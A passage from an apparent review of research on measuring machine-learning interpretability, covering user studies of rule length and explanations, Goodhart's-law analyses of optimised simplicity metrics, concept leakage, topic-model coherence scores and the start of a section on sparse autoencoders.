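People did not prefer the shorter rules in any of the four domains, and in two they preferred the longer ones. The mushroom result looks the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules, so a few unusually convincing long rules could account for much of it. The team also treated every judgement as independent, although one worker could make many, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty of these results.

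The result does not conflict with the finding that people use shorter rule sets faster. The instructions defined "plausible" as seeming reasonable or likely to be true, which differs from being easy to follow. A person could apply the rule about smell quickly and still find the rule with four conditions more plausible.

### Why a longer rule can seem more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues look for an explanation in the psychology of judgement, starting with the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In symbols, with *L* for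 the description of Linda:

P(bank teller and feminist | L) ≤ P(bank teller | L)

Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people judge probability by resemblance, and the longer description resembles Linda more closely. A rule with several fitting conditions may likewise resemble people's idea of a poisonous mushroom more closely than a rule with one.

The comparison with rules is loose. An extra detail about Linda can only make the statement less probable, but an extra condition in the "if" part of a rule can make the rule more or less accurate, so preferring the longer rule does not break any law of probability. The preference was unwarranted in this experiment only because the researchers had mostly matched the two rules for accuracy, without telling the participants.

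People may also misread the word "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means he invited both groups, not just the people who belonged to both. Someone who reads a rule this way would think each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it actually makes it cover fewer. To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues gave new participants extra screening questions, in which one of the rules contained conditions that could not both be true. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared, with τ falling from 0.20 to −0.03. For rules about mushrooms, τ fell only from 0.37 to 0.28.

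This is some evidence that misreading contributed to the preference, but the screening also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the opening quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the city rules and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom rules. Those who remained may have been more careful readers in general, and may have learned little about "and" from the extra questions.

Another possible explanation is the relevance of the conditions. Other workers rated how relevant each condition was to the prediction, and people tended to prefer the rule whose conditions were rated more relevant. A rule's most relevant condition mattered more than the average relevance of its conditions. In the mushroom domain, preference rose with the relevance of the best attribute (τ = 0.27) but fell slightly as average relevance rose (τ = −0.11). A longer rule has more chances to include one condition that people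 find convincing, and they may overlook the less relevant ones. These figures are correlations, because nobody added or removed relevant conditions at random.

In a further experiment, the team told some participants how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule predicted that English-language films have bad ratings, and was right for 52% of 995 films. A longer version applied only to English-language films released in 2010, and was right for 53% of 55 films. With so few films in the second group, the one-point difference means very little. Across all the film rules, people who saw these figures favoured the rule with the higher percentage (τ = 0.24) but did not favour the rule that covered more films. Longer rules often fit their own data better while covering fewer cases, so showing both figures could lead people to prefer long rules backed by little evidence.

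Fürnkranz and colleagues also tested whether people prefer rules that mention familiar things. They estimated familiarity from links between Wikipedia pages and found no significant relation with preference, though links are a crude measure of what crowd workers recognise.

Their last suggestion, semantic coherence, comes from earlier studies by members of the same team, in which people tended to trust rules whose conditions belonged together. For example, people would accept that a city has a high quality of living if it has been a European Capital of Culture and is home to many book publishers, but the rule seemed less plausible to them if the second condition was about the number of airlines founded there.

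Gabriel and colleagues (2014) built a rule learner that favours conditions with related meanings, using a database of word meanings to measure how close they are. It lost little accuracy. This is possible when many combinations of attributes divide the data in the same way. In French unemployment data, latitude and longitude together separate the mainland from the overseas departments, but so do less natural pairs that mix geography with population. A designer can therefore choose the coherent pair without losing accuracy. But people who find the coherent rule more convincing have no better reason to trust it, because both pairs make the same split.

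### Do high ratings go with better performance?

People's preference for longer explanations would matter less if they rated the most helpful explanations highest. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people do this in a study of 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that either labelled film reviews as positive or negative, or estimated from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

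The study compared five kinds of post-hoc or built-in explanation. LIME fits a small linear model around one input and lists five features with their weights. Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction. The prototype method shows a similar example from the data, and the decision-boundary method shows which edits would flip the output. A composite combined all four. Students made predictions before and after seeing explanations, which allowed a comparison of each student's two scores. They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

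| Explanation | Rating, reviews | Change in accuracy, reviews | Rating, income | Change in accuracy, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

The changes are in percentage points and combine ordinary and counterfactual simulation. Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. The composite contained the most information and had the second-highest rating for both kinds of data, but it improved predictions on the income data by just 0.3 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by task instead, the prototype method raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points, although it had the lowest rating on the income data. They made twenty such comparisons, some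 overlapping, and two were significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance.

Averages for five methods cannot show much about whether ratings predict performance, so Hase and Bansal also looked at individual answers to the counterfactual questions. They checked whether students who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to answer correctly. The estimated effect of moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income.

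These ranges include zero, but they also include effects large enough to matter. If each extra rating point went with five more correct answers in a hundred, ratings would be a useful guide. Hase and Bansal's study gives no support for using ratings in place of a simulation test, but, as they acknowledge, it does not show that the two are unrelated.

#### Feeling informed about a refused loan

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) found clearer gaps between what people believed and what they could do. John-Mathews asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group got no explanation. Another saw a transparent model, a logistic regression shown as a points table for six features. The other two groups got post-hoc explanations of a neural network. One saw Shapley values (the method behind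 SHAP), which show how much each feature mattered, and the other saw "what if" statements, which give the loan amount and duration at which the decision would change.

Everyone rated their own understanding from 1 to 7, then answered two test questions on each topic. The table gives the average rating, followed by the average number of correct answers out of two.

| | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | "What if" statements |
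|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the algorithm | 4.06 / 1.06 | 4.90 / 1.36 | 4.45 / 1.52 | 3.98 / 1.16 |
| Knowing what to change to get the loan | 3.97 / 0.49 | 4.84 / 1.36 | 4.46 / 0.55 | 4.86 / 1.05 |
| Predicting the result for another application | 3.93 / 0.78 | 5.02 / 1.22 | 4.31 / 0.80 | 4.36 / 0.56 |

Shapley values made people feel more able to change their application without making them noticeably better at it. John-Mathews explains that a person may learn that the loan's duration counted against them without learning what a shorter one would do. When predicting the outcomes of other applications, people shown the "what if" statements felt more capable than those given no explanation but got fewer answers right. John-Mathews suggests that the statements drew attention to the loan's amount and duration and away from everything else.

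The test of what to change was harder than it sounds, because one of the correct answers was to ask for €3,500 rather than €1,000, and most people would expect a smaller loan to be easier to get. This helps to explain why the group without an explanation averaged only 0.49, when choosing at random between the two changes would give an average of 1. People who saw the points table overcame this sensible assumption more often than people who saw the statements that contained the relevant thresholds.

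John-Mathews concludes that designers should prefer transparent models where possible. The points table improved all six measures, so for this model the ratings and the test results agreed. But every participant considered the same refused application, and John-Mathews calls the results preliminary. The study also compares group averages, which do not show whether the individuals who felt most confident did best. It did not vary the size of the points table, so it provides no evidence that fewer features would have helped.

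#### Black boxes in public policy

Not every study finds an advantage for transparent models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute between people who think more accurate models are harder to explain and people who think this trade-off is uncommon in practice. Both sides usually assume that a small tree or a linear model is easier to understand than a black box.

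Bell and colleagues (2022) questioned that assumption in two public-policy settings. They asked people to judge black-box and interpretable models and to do tasks such as predicting a model's output. The interpretable models had no clear advantage. Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information about a model can confuse people, which is similar to the overload explanation for the apartment experiments. A points table for six features may be easier to understand than many models that count as interpretable, so this result and the one from France can both be right.

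### Preferences that a count cannot explain

People also have preferences between options of the same size. *Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026) studied these preferences with packing problems, in which a computer has to fit as much as possible into bins of limited capacity. Each problem had seven to nine items and four to six bins. Participants saw two optimal solutions to the same problem and chose the one they found easier to understand.

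The team measured three properties of each solution:

- how far it departed from a simple "greedy" method, which takes the largest bin first and fills it with the largest items that fit
- how complicated the contents of each bin were, given the number of items, their relative sizes and the empty space
- how far the bins and items on the screen were from being sorted by size

The 73 people in the analysis tended to choose the solution that was simpler on each measure, which was the researchers' main preregistered prediction. When the right-hand solution was one standard deviation more disordered on the screen, the odds of people choosing it fell by 31%. The odds fell by 27% for the same increase in departures from the greedy method and by 21% for the same increase in the complexity of its bins. Together, the measures accounted for only about 8% of the variation in choices, so most of what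 makes a packing solution seem clear remains unexplained.

Display order had the largest effect of the three measures, and a designer can improve it by sorting the rows and columns without changing the solution. Sorting may well help people use a solution, but this experiment could not show that because nobody had to use one. Pegler and colleagues recognise that some people may have chosen the solution that looked neater, and propose asking people to finish a half-packed solution or find an error in one. People chose about 4% faster for each standard deviation of difference between the two solutions' distances from the greedy method. This was the only reliable result on speed, although an earlier, exploratory round had linked all three measures to faster choices.

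#### Four versions of one loan model

In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) reduced a formula for predicting loan defaults from 42 features to seven. The formula raises each feature to a power, such as 1.92 for total interest received and −1.77 for total payments, and multiplies the results. They then rewrote it in three simpler forms. A directional rule keeps only whether each feature raises or lowers the risk, a scorecard gives points for yes-or-no conditions, and a tally counts how many of those conditions hold.

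All four versions of the loan model use the same seven features, so they have the same sparsity, but their accuracy is very different. The table uses PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model picks out the rare cases it is meant to detect. A random ranking would score about 0.10 on the loan data and 0.09 on a second dataset, which covers fraud.

| Version | PR-AUC, loans | PR-AUC, fraud |
|---|---|---|
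| Shortened formula | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.639 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.333 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.291 |

The 36 people who assessed the versions found all three simpler forms easier than the formula, but they disagreed about which they would use. Respondents who worked in finance or risk chose the directional rule 57% of the time and a scorecard or tally 29%. AI researchers chose the directional rule 18% of the time and a scorecard or tally 72%. Respondents had no information about accuracy, so the AI researchers did not know they were mostly choosing the weakest models. A company that picked a version by asking AI researchers would lose more than half of the formula's score on loans.

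Understanding hardly varied, with 92% to 100% of answers correct for every version. However, respondents only had to say how one stated condition affected the prediction, which is much easier than working out the prediction for a whole application. The directional rule might do badly on that harder task. In words, it predicts default when interest received is high, total payment is low and five other conditions hold. For a borrower who meets only some of these conditions, the computer multiplies and divides the original values to reach a prediction, but the wording omits this step. People may have found the rule easy partly because this difficult step is missing. Lumadjeng and colleagues call their assessment exploratory, and with 14 finance respondents and 20 AI researchers, the split between professions needs a larger study.

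#### A separate model for each user

If people want different things from a model, designers could try to give each person their own. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tried this with additive models that predict demand for rental bikes. The Rashomon effect is that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. The team prepared 92 versions with similar accuracy, which varied in which features they left out, how many interactions between features they included and how detailed their curves were. Some versions also restricted a curve to only rising or only falling.

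In an experiment with 108 people, some received models personalised by an algorithm and the rest formed a control group. The algorithm showed a user one version of a model, recorded whether it had worked for them, and used the answer to choose the next. Users in the personalised group ended up with a variety of models instead of one common favourite. Personalisation had no significant effect on the quality of the insights people drew from the models or on how they perceived them.

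Some of the variety may be due to chance rather than different needs, because the algorithm makes some of its choices at random and could send similar people to different versions. The lack of a benefit from personalisation is also hard to interpret, because there may have been little to improve. Rosenberger and colleagues report that both groups felt they understood their models well, and with only five features in the data, even the most detailed version may have been easy enough for most people.

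## What happens when a simplicity metric is optimised

In most user studies so far, researchers chose the size of the models. But when a designer adds a simplicity metric to the training target, or picks the model with the lowest count from hundreds of candidates, the resulting models score well because an algorithm searched for good scores. Whether people understand those models better depends on what made the scores good.

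### The goal plus a discrepancy

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* starts from a one-line model of a proxy:

M = G + ξ

For a simplicity metric, the goal G is how well people understand a model, and the metric M is the model's simplicity score on the same scale, with higher scores for fewer parts. The discrepancy ξ = M − G is the part of the score that understanding doesn't account for. It is positive for a ten-rule list full of baffling conditions and negative for a thirty-rule list that follows a doctor's usual reasoning.

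Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and the same variance. Neither term is then more likely than the other to be behind a high score, so on average each contributes half:

E[G | M = m] = m/2

Half of any apparent gain is real. If understanding has a standard deviation of 1 and a designer picks the top scorer from 100 candidates, that model will have an average score of about 3.5 and a true level of understanding of about 1.8. With a perfect measure, the designer would have picked a model at about 2.5. The score overstates the improvement, but the designer still does much better than by choosing at random.

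Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the two terms are independent. Write *a* for the variance of the goal, *b* for the variance of the discrepancy and *c* for their covariance, which is negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. For a high threshold *m*, the average goal among models that score above it is roughly

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

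If the goal and the discrepancy have no covariance, the fraction is one half when their variances are equal and a quarter when the discrepancy has three times the variance of the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi state this result for goals that vary more than the discrepancy, which ensures that the fraction is positive. If the discrepancy varies more, the fraction can be negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −0.25, so people understand the top-scoring models less well than they understand an average model. This could happen if the changes that most improve a model's score also make the model more confusing.

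### Heavy tails

Very large discrepancies almost never occur under a normal distribution, but under a heavy-tailed one they are rare yet frequent enough to dominate the top of a ranking.

Suppose people's understanding of the candidate models is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the metric is usually off by no more than half a point. But one model in a thousand has a loophole that adds at least 50 points to its score and is unrelated to understanding. A designer who keeps the highest-scoring tenth gets models with an average understanding above 9, while one who keeps only the top thousandth gets only loophole models, whose average understanding is 5, the same as for models picked at random.

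*On Goodhart's law* proves a version of this for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a discrepancy that follows a power law, meaning that the probability density of a discrepancy of size *x* falls in proportion to x^(−β). As the designer becomes more selective, the average goal rises at first, then drops back to the average for unselected models. The reason lies in how far models overshoot the threshold. Once *m* is high enough, the average score of the models that pass it and have goal *g* is

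m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

A model that people understand badly (one with a small *g*) needs a bigger discrepancy to pass. Under a power law, models that need a bigger discrepancy also overshoot by more, so among the top scorers, a higher score goes with worse understanding.

If the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, which has a thinner tail than a power law, the goal's average value rises and then levels off without falling.

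As long as the discrepancy is independent of the goal, selecting by the metric can't do worse than picking at random. A model that people understand well needs a smaller discrepancy to reach any given score, so selection never makes such models rarer. Selection can do worse than random only if the discrepancy depends on the goal. In the invented example, a loophole that also cut understanding to 2 would leave the most selective designer with models far worse than random ones.

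Both papers construct such cases. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's, the average goal falls towards its minimum of zero in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where a larger *k* means a thinner tail. The goal falls faster when the tail is thinner, the opposite of what one might expect from the independent case. A designer therefore needs to know how the discrepancy relates to understanding, as well as how often it is large.

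*On Goodhart's law* also gives a rough limit on how selective to be when the discrepancy has a heavy tail. If ρ is the correlation between metric and goal across all candidates, it can be counter-productive to keep a smaller share of them than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, a designer can safely narrow the candidates to just under half, and with 0.99, to 14%. Safely narrowing them to the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. Piltaver and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between leaf count and people's ratings of trees, which is very high for this field, but under the formula a designer could keep no fewer than the best quarter. They did not measure how the discrepancy between leaf counts and ratings was distributed, so it is unknown whether this limit applies to leaf counts.

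A simulation in the same paper shows that optimising a metric can give a poor result even when the metric correlates well with the goal overall. It compares 100,000 recommendation algorithms for a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen, a drift that the metric underestimates. The metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across all the algorithms, but the algorithm with the best metric scored 986 on the goal, while the best available score was 56,539.

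### Lower counts without better understanding

For a simplicity metric, the most obvious loophole is to move complexity into the inputs, as the vendor with the "risk index" did. Take the apartment model with eight features and define a new input *z* that does all the work:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

ŷ = w₀ + z

Combining the eight inputs into one index reduces the number of non-zero weights from 8 to 1. The predictions stay the same, but the model is no easier to understand, because anyone working out a price still needs the eight original weights. If a neural network had learned the index, they couldn't look those weights up. An L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because even with all inputs on a common scale, it applies to one weight instead of eight.

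Combining inputs can also make a model easier to understand. Doctors know body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and may find one term for it easier to follow than separate terms for height and weight. Body mass index and *z* each add one to the count, even though only body mass index is already a cognitive chunk for the reader. A stricter metric could count every raw input that goes into an index. The count for the apartment model would then return to eight, but body mass index would count as two.

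A model can also become too small to be useful. Suppose 10% of borrowers default, and an algorithm chooses the tree that minimises error rate plus λ times the number of leaves. The last three columns show this total for three values of λ.

| Tree | Error rate | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 leaves | 5% | 0.066 | 0.130 | 0.370 |
| 4 leaves | 7% | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.150 |
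| 1 leaf | 10% | 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.120 |

The algorithm picks the largest tree under the weakest penalty, the four-leaf tree under the middle one, and the one-leaf tree under the strongest. The one-leaf tree predicts that everyone will repay. People can simulate it perfectly, but it misses every borrower who defaults. Simulation results alone don't reveal this problem, so researchers also need to report how well the model predicts. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem when their first penalty for regional trees reduced the easy groups of patients to a single prediction.

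Small models may also seem clear only because they were fitted to easy problems, which can lead to the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Suppose trees with 3, 5 and 7 leaves solve an easy problem, and people predict their outputs correctly 94%, 93% and 92% of the time. Trees with 23, 25 and 27 leaves solve a hard problem, and people score 71%, 70% and 69%. Across all six trees, the correlation between size and accuracy is nearly perfect. A designer who overlooked the difference in difficulty might conclude that cutting a tree from 25 leaves to 5 would raise people's scores by 23 points.

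Within each problem, though, removing two leaves gains only one point. If that trend continued, cutting 20 leaves would gain about 10 points, and the other 13 points reflect the problem's difficulty. The designer would gain less than expected even though no loophole was involved.

### Weak proxies and broken proxies

When models score well on a simplicity metric but people don't understand them any better, the metric may have been a weak proxy all along, or it may have been a good one until people optimised it. Only the second case is Goodhart's law in the usual sense. To show it, a researcher needs evidence that the metric tracked understanding before optimisation and stopped doing so as optimisation increased.

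A low correlation between metric and understanding among optimised models isn't enough to show that the metric is a broken proxy. In the example with independent normal terms of equal variance, the correlation is 0.71 across all models but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers. The underlying relation is the same, but the top scorers have similar scores, so most of the remaining differences in understanding come from other things. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this kind of case benign because the goal keeps rising as the correlation falls towards zero. It would be clearer evidence of a broken proxy if understanding stalled or got worse while the score kept improving.

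### Sparsity in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for named concepts, such as "black wing" or "red bill", and then a linear layer turns those scores into a class, such as a species of bird. A person can look at the concepts to see why the model chose that species. Since a model may have hundreds of concepts, designers often penalise the number active for each image.

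The explanation fails if the scores contain information about the class that the concept names don't convey, a problem called concept leakage. Crows and ravens both have black wings, for example, but a model might score "black wing" at 0.81 for crows and 0.83 for ravens. The linear layer can use that difference to tell the species apart, but a person who reads "black wing" for both can't. A model might also activate "red bill" for a bird with a grey bill because this helps separate two species. Training for accuracy encourages both problems because it rewards correct predictions regardless of how the model reaches them.

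Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measured the second kind of failure on a set of 11,780 bird photographs. Human annotators had recorded which of 312 attributes were present in each one. The researchers computed three numbers for each model:

- sparsity, which here means the share of concepts that are inactive for an image, so a higher value is sparser
- precision, the share of active concepts that the annotators had marked as present
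- accuracy, the share of photographs for which the model gives the right species

Their Clarity score is the harmonic mean of the three:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

A harmonic mean is pulled towards its smallest component, so a model can't make up for wrong concepts by using very few of them.

The table compares two models that choose active concepts in the same way. One learned to recognise the attributes from the annotators' labels. The other took its concept scores from a vision-language model, which was trained to match images with text and did not have those labels.

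| Source of the concept scores | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | 77.5% | 96.6% | 53.8% | 0.72 |
| Vision-language model | 76.4% | 95.6% | 18.2% | 0.38 |

The two models are almost equal in accuracy and sparsity. The first uses about 11 concepts per photograph, of which roughly six are right, while the second uses about 14, of which two or three are right. The vision-language model on its own was barely better than chance at recognising the attributes (AUC 0.565). The classifier built on it still named the correct species three times in four, so much of the useful information must have passed through concepts with the wrong names.

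This is good evidence that a model can score well on sparsity and still have a serious fault, but it doesn't show that optimising sparsity caused it. Within each method, precision generally rose as the models became sparser. The low precision seems to come from pressure for accuracy on concepts that were poorly matched to their names from the start. For these models, sparsity seems to have been a weak proxy even before it was optimised.

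#### Clarity and people's trust

Panousis and Marcos then showed 50 people 30 images each, with the active concepts and how much each one counted for or against the classification. Participants judged from the concepts whether the model had classified the image correctly, on a five-point scale from "almost sure it's wrong" to "almost sure it's right". A model's trust score was the average of these answers.

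| Metric | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 | 0.24 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 |

Judging by the p-values, each correlation was calculated from just eight models. That is too few to establish that Clarity predicts trust better than precision alone, and the true correlation for sparsity could be anywhere from slightly negative to above 0.9. Panousis and Marcos also report that a version of Clarity without sparsity had the same correlation with trust. They explain that sparsity and precision rose together in their models, which makes it hard to say what sparsity adds.

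A high trust score means that people tended to believe the model had the right answer, not that they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If anything, people trusted the less accurate models more, although that correlation could easily be due to chance.

Panousis and Marcos suggest building precision into the training target. Unlike sparsity, this would penalise models for activating the wrong concepts. But a model could still leak information through the exact scores of correct concepts, as in the crow and raven example, and precision would not detect this because it depends only on which concepts are active.

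### Fit and coherence in topic models

Research on topic models has the longest record of comparing an optimised score with human judgement. A topic model finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same documents, and describes each document as a mixture of topics. A person reads a topic's most probable words, such as "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting", to see what it is about. Researchers optimise these models for automatic measures of quality, not counts of parts, so this work isn't evidence about sparsity or rule length, but it does show what can happen when a field relies on a score instead of readers.

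#### Held-out likelihood

For years, the standard score for topic models was held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the words of documents it has not seen. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested in *Reading Tea Leaves* whether models with better scores also had topics that made more sense to people. They fitted three kinds of model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia.

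In the word intrusion task, people saw five top words from a topic and one word from elsewhere, and picked the one that didn't belong. The intruder is easy to spot in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" because the other words are all animals. One real topic included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. In a second task, people read the title and opening of a document and picked the one topic of four that didn't fit it.

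The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, usually had the best likelihood but did worst in the human tasks. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older and simpler method, usually did best at word intrusion. People tended to find it harder to spot the intruder in topics from models with higher likelihood. Chang and colleagues suggest that likelihood improves as topics become more numerous and fine-grained, and that very fine-grained topics are less useful to people.

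The algorithms were fitted to predict words, so likelihood was close to their training target. But nobody had shown that likelihood tracked how well people could understand the topics. Chang and colleagues describe their study as the first to validate the assumed coherence of topics with human experiments. Their result shows that likelihood was the wrong proxy for human understanding, but doesn't establish whether it had ever been a good one.

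#### Automated coherence

Researchers responded with scores meant to imitate human judgement. The most common, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), is based on how often a topic's top words appear near each other in a large collection of text. For a pair of words, it is

NPMI(wᵢ, wⱼ) = log[P(wᵢ, wⱼ) / (P(wᵢ)P(wⱼ))] / −log P(wᵢ, wⱼ)

where P(wᵢ) is the share of short stretches of text that contain the first word and P(wᵢ, wⱼ) is the share that contain both. Words that occur independently score 0, and words that only ever occur together score 1. In 2014, Lau and colleagues found that scores of this kind rose with human judgements of topics from classical models such as LDA. Unlike likelihood, NPMI therefore had some human evidence behind it when the field adopted it.

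Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, asked whether the relationship still held for newer topic models based on neural networks. They reviewed 40 papers that claimed better topics from such models, and none included a systematic human evaluation. They also tried 164 settings each for LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, and kept the version of each model with the highest NPMI. At least 15 people then judged each sampled topic, either rating how related its words were on a three-point scale or finding an intruder.

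D-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, and LDA came second. The models were much closer together in people's judgements, with LDA doing better on ratings and D-VAE doing better on word intrusion.

For individual topics, NPMI still rose with human scores, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the texts used. Hoyle and colleagues also drew random sets of topics and compared them as if they came from competing models. Across the automated metrics they tried, 19% to 48% of the significant differences were not matched by a meaningful difference in people's answers.

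Part of the explanation is that automated coherence, measured here by NPMI, gives higher scores to obscure words. If two words each appear in 1% of text passages, and half of the passages with one also contain the other, their NPMI is 0.74. If each word appears in only 0.01% of passages, with the same overlap, their NPMI is 0.86. People said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for topics from LDA and ETM, but in only 70% for topics from D-VAE. One D-VAE topic, made up of stock-market abbreviations such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr", had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of 1.6 out of 3. A topic about Medicare, hospitals and the uninsured had an NPMI of only 0.13 but a rating of 2.8.

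A financial analyst might find the stock-market topic clear. When Hoyle and colleagues left out the answers of people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores improved substantially, but the automated scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

This comes closer to Goodhart's law than the likelihood result does, because the field had evidence for the proxy before making it a target. The neural models also reach higher NPMI values than anyone had checked against human judgement, which is the setting for an extremal failure. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation, because people judged only the version of each model with the highest NPMI. Lower-scoring versions might have had better or worse topics. The original link may also have been less reliable than it seemed, since Hoyle and colleagues calculate that the eight judges per topic in earlier studies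 were too few. Having people judge topics from all 164 settings would show whether their scores level off or fall as NPMI rises.

### An explainer that survived optimisation

Optimising a metric doesn't always ruin it as a measure. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) built an explainer that searches directly for explanations with the best score on the metric used to judge it. The explainer also performed well on most other tests.

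The explanations rank the words of a film review by how much they matter to a neural network's prediction. The scores measure faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does, so they too are quality scores rather than counts. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the network's confidence as a program deletes the words in order of importance, and a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is the average gap between the network's confidence and its original value as the program adds the words to an empty text in the same order, and a smaller gap is better. Zhou and Shah combined the two by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness.

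Their search builds the ranking one word at a time, trying every remaining word in the next place and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They tested it on one network and a set of film-review sentences averaging 19 words. The table compares it with LIME, SHAP and a random ranking.

| Test | Optimised explainer | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (the target) | 0.720 | 0.649 | 0.578 | 0.006 |
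| Share of words to delete before the verdict flips (lower is better) | 25.2% | 28.1% | 36.1% | 72.3% |
| Verdicts that flip when the top word goes | 25.0% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 3.4% |
| Rank correlation with the effect of deleting each word alone | 0.438 | 0.527 | 0.369 | 0.004 |

The optimised explainer scored best on the metric it was optimised for and was competitive on three other tests. On a fourth, which checks whether confidence rises steadily as words are added back, the random ranking beat every real explainer. Zhou and Shah take this as a sign that the test is flawed.

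They also checked for overfitting by shuffling the rankings. If the search had relied on fragile quirks of the network, even slight shuffling should have made its scores collapse. The scores fell a little faster than other explainers' scores on some measures, but remained the best on the target metric even after a lot of shuffling.

The most convincing check used networks whose reasoning the researchers had controlled. They gave reviews random labels, then planted words that revealed the label, so that a network had to rely on those words to do well. When the clue was a single added word, the optimised explainer and LIME both found it every time. When the clue was a sentence added to reviews with one of the two labels, the optimised explainer ranked 92% of the sentence's words at the top, compared with 84% for LIME. When reviews with either label received a sentence, the optimised explainer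 did slightly worse than LIME (67% against 72%).

These results are evidence against the idea that any score becomes worthless once it is optimised. They are weaker evidence that the explanations improve understanding, because no person used them. Most of the other tests also involve deleting words and observing how the network responds, so an explainer that does well on one is more likely to do well on the rest.

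The search also had very little freedom, since it could reorder the words of a review but not alter the network or the review itself. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) examines the case where the network can change too. Because a review with words missing looks different from a complete one, a network can behave one way on complete reviews and another on the cut-down versions used for scoring. Changing only its behaviour on the cut-down versions can therefore improve its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, and the paper concludes that these scores stop being useful once optimised.

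The two findings are compatible, and the difference between them suggests fixing a model's inputs before optimising a simplicity metric. The eight-feature apartment model could reach a feature count of one only because the designer was free to invent a new input. With fixed inputs, an algorithm could lower the count only by dropping features, and the loss would show up in the model's predictions.

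## Sparsity as a metric inside neural networks

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks invent new variables, like the single index in the apartment model. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, many of which are the outputs of individual neurons. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, so a person learns little by looking at them one at a time. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them. Researchers therefore try to replace the neurons with new units that each have one meaning, or to train networks whose neurons are easier to interpret. In both cases, they usually judge progress by counting active units or non-zero weights.

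### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that a researcher trains on the activations of the model under study. It converts a list of activations *x* into a longer list *h*, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds *x* from *h*:

h = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Dh + d

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of *h* belongs to one unit, and the matching column of *D* is the pattern of activations that the unit contributes when it is active. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic training target as

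minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

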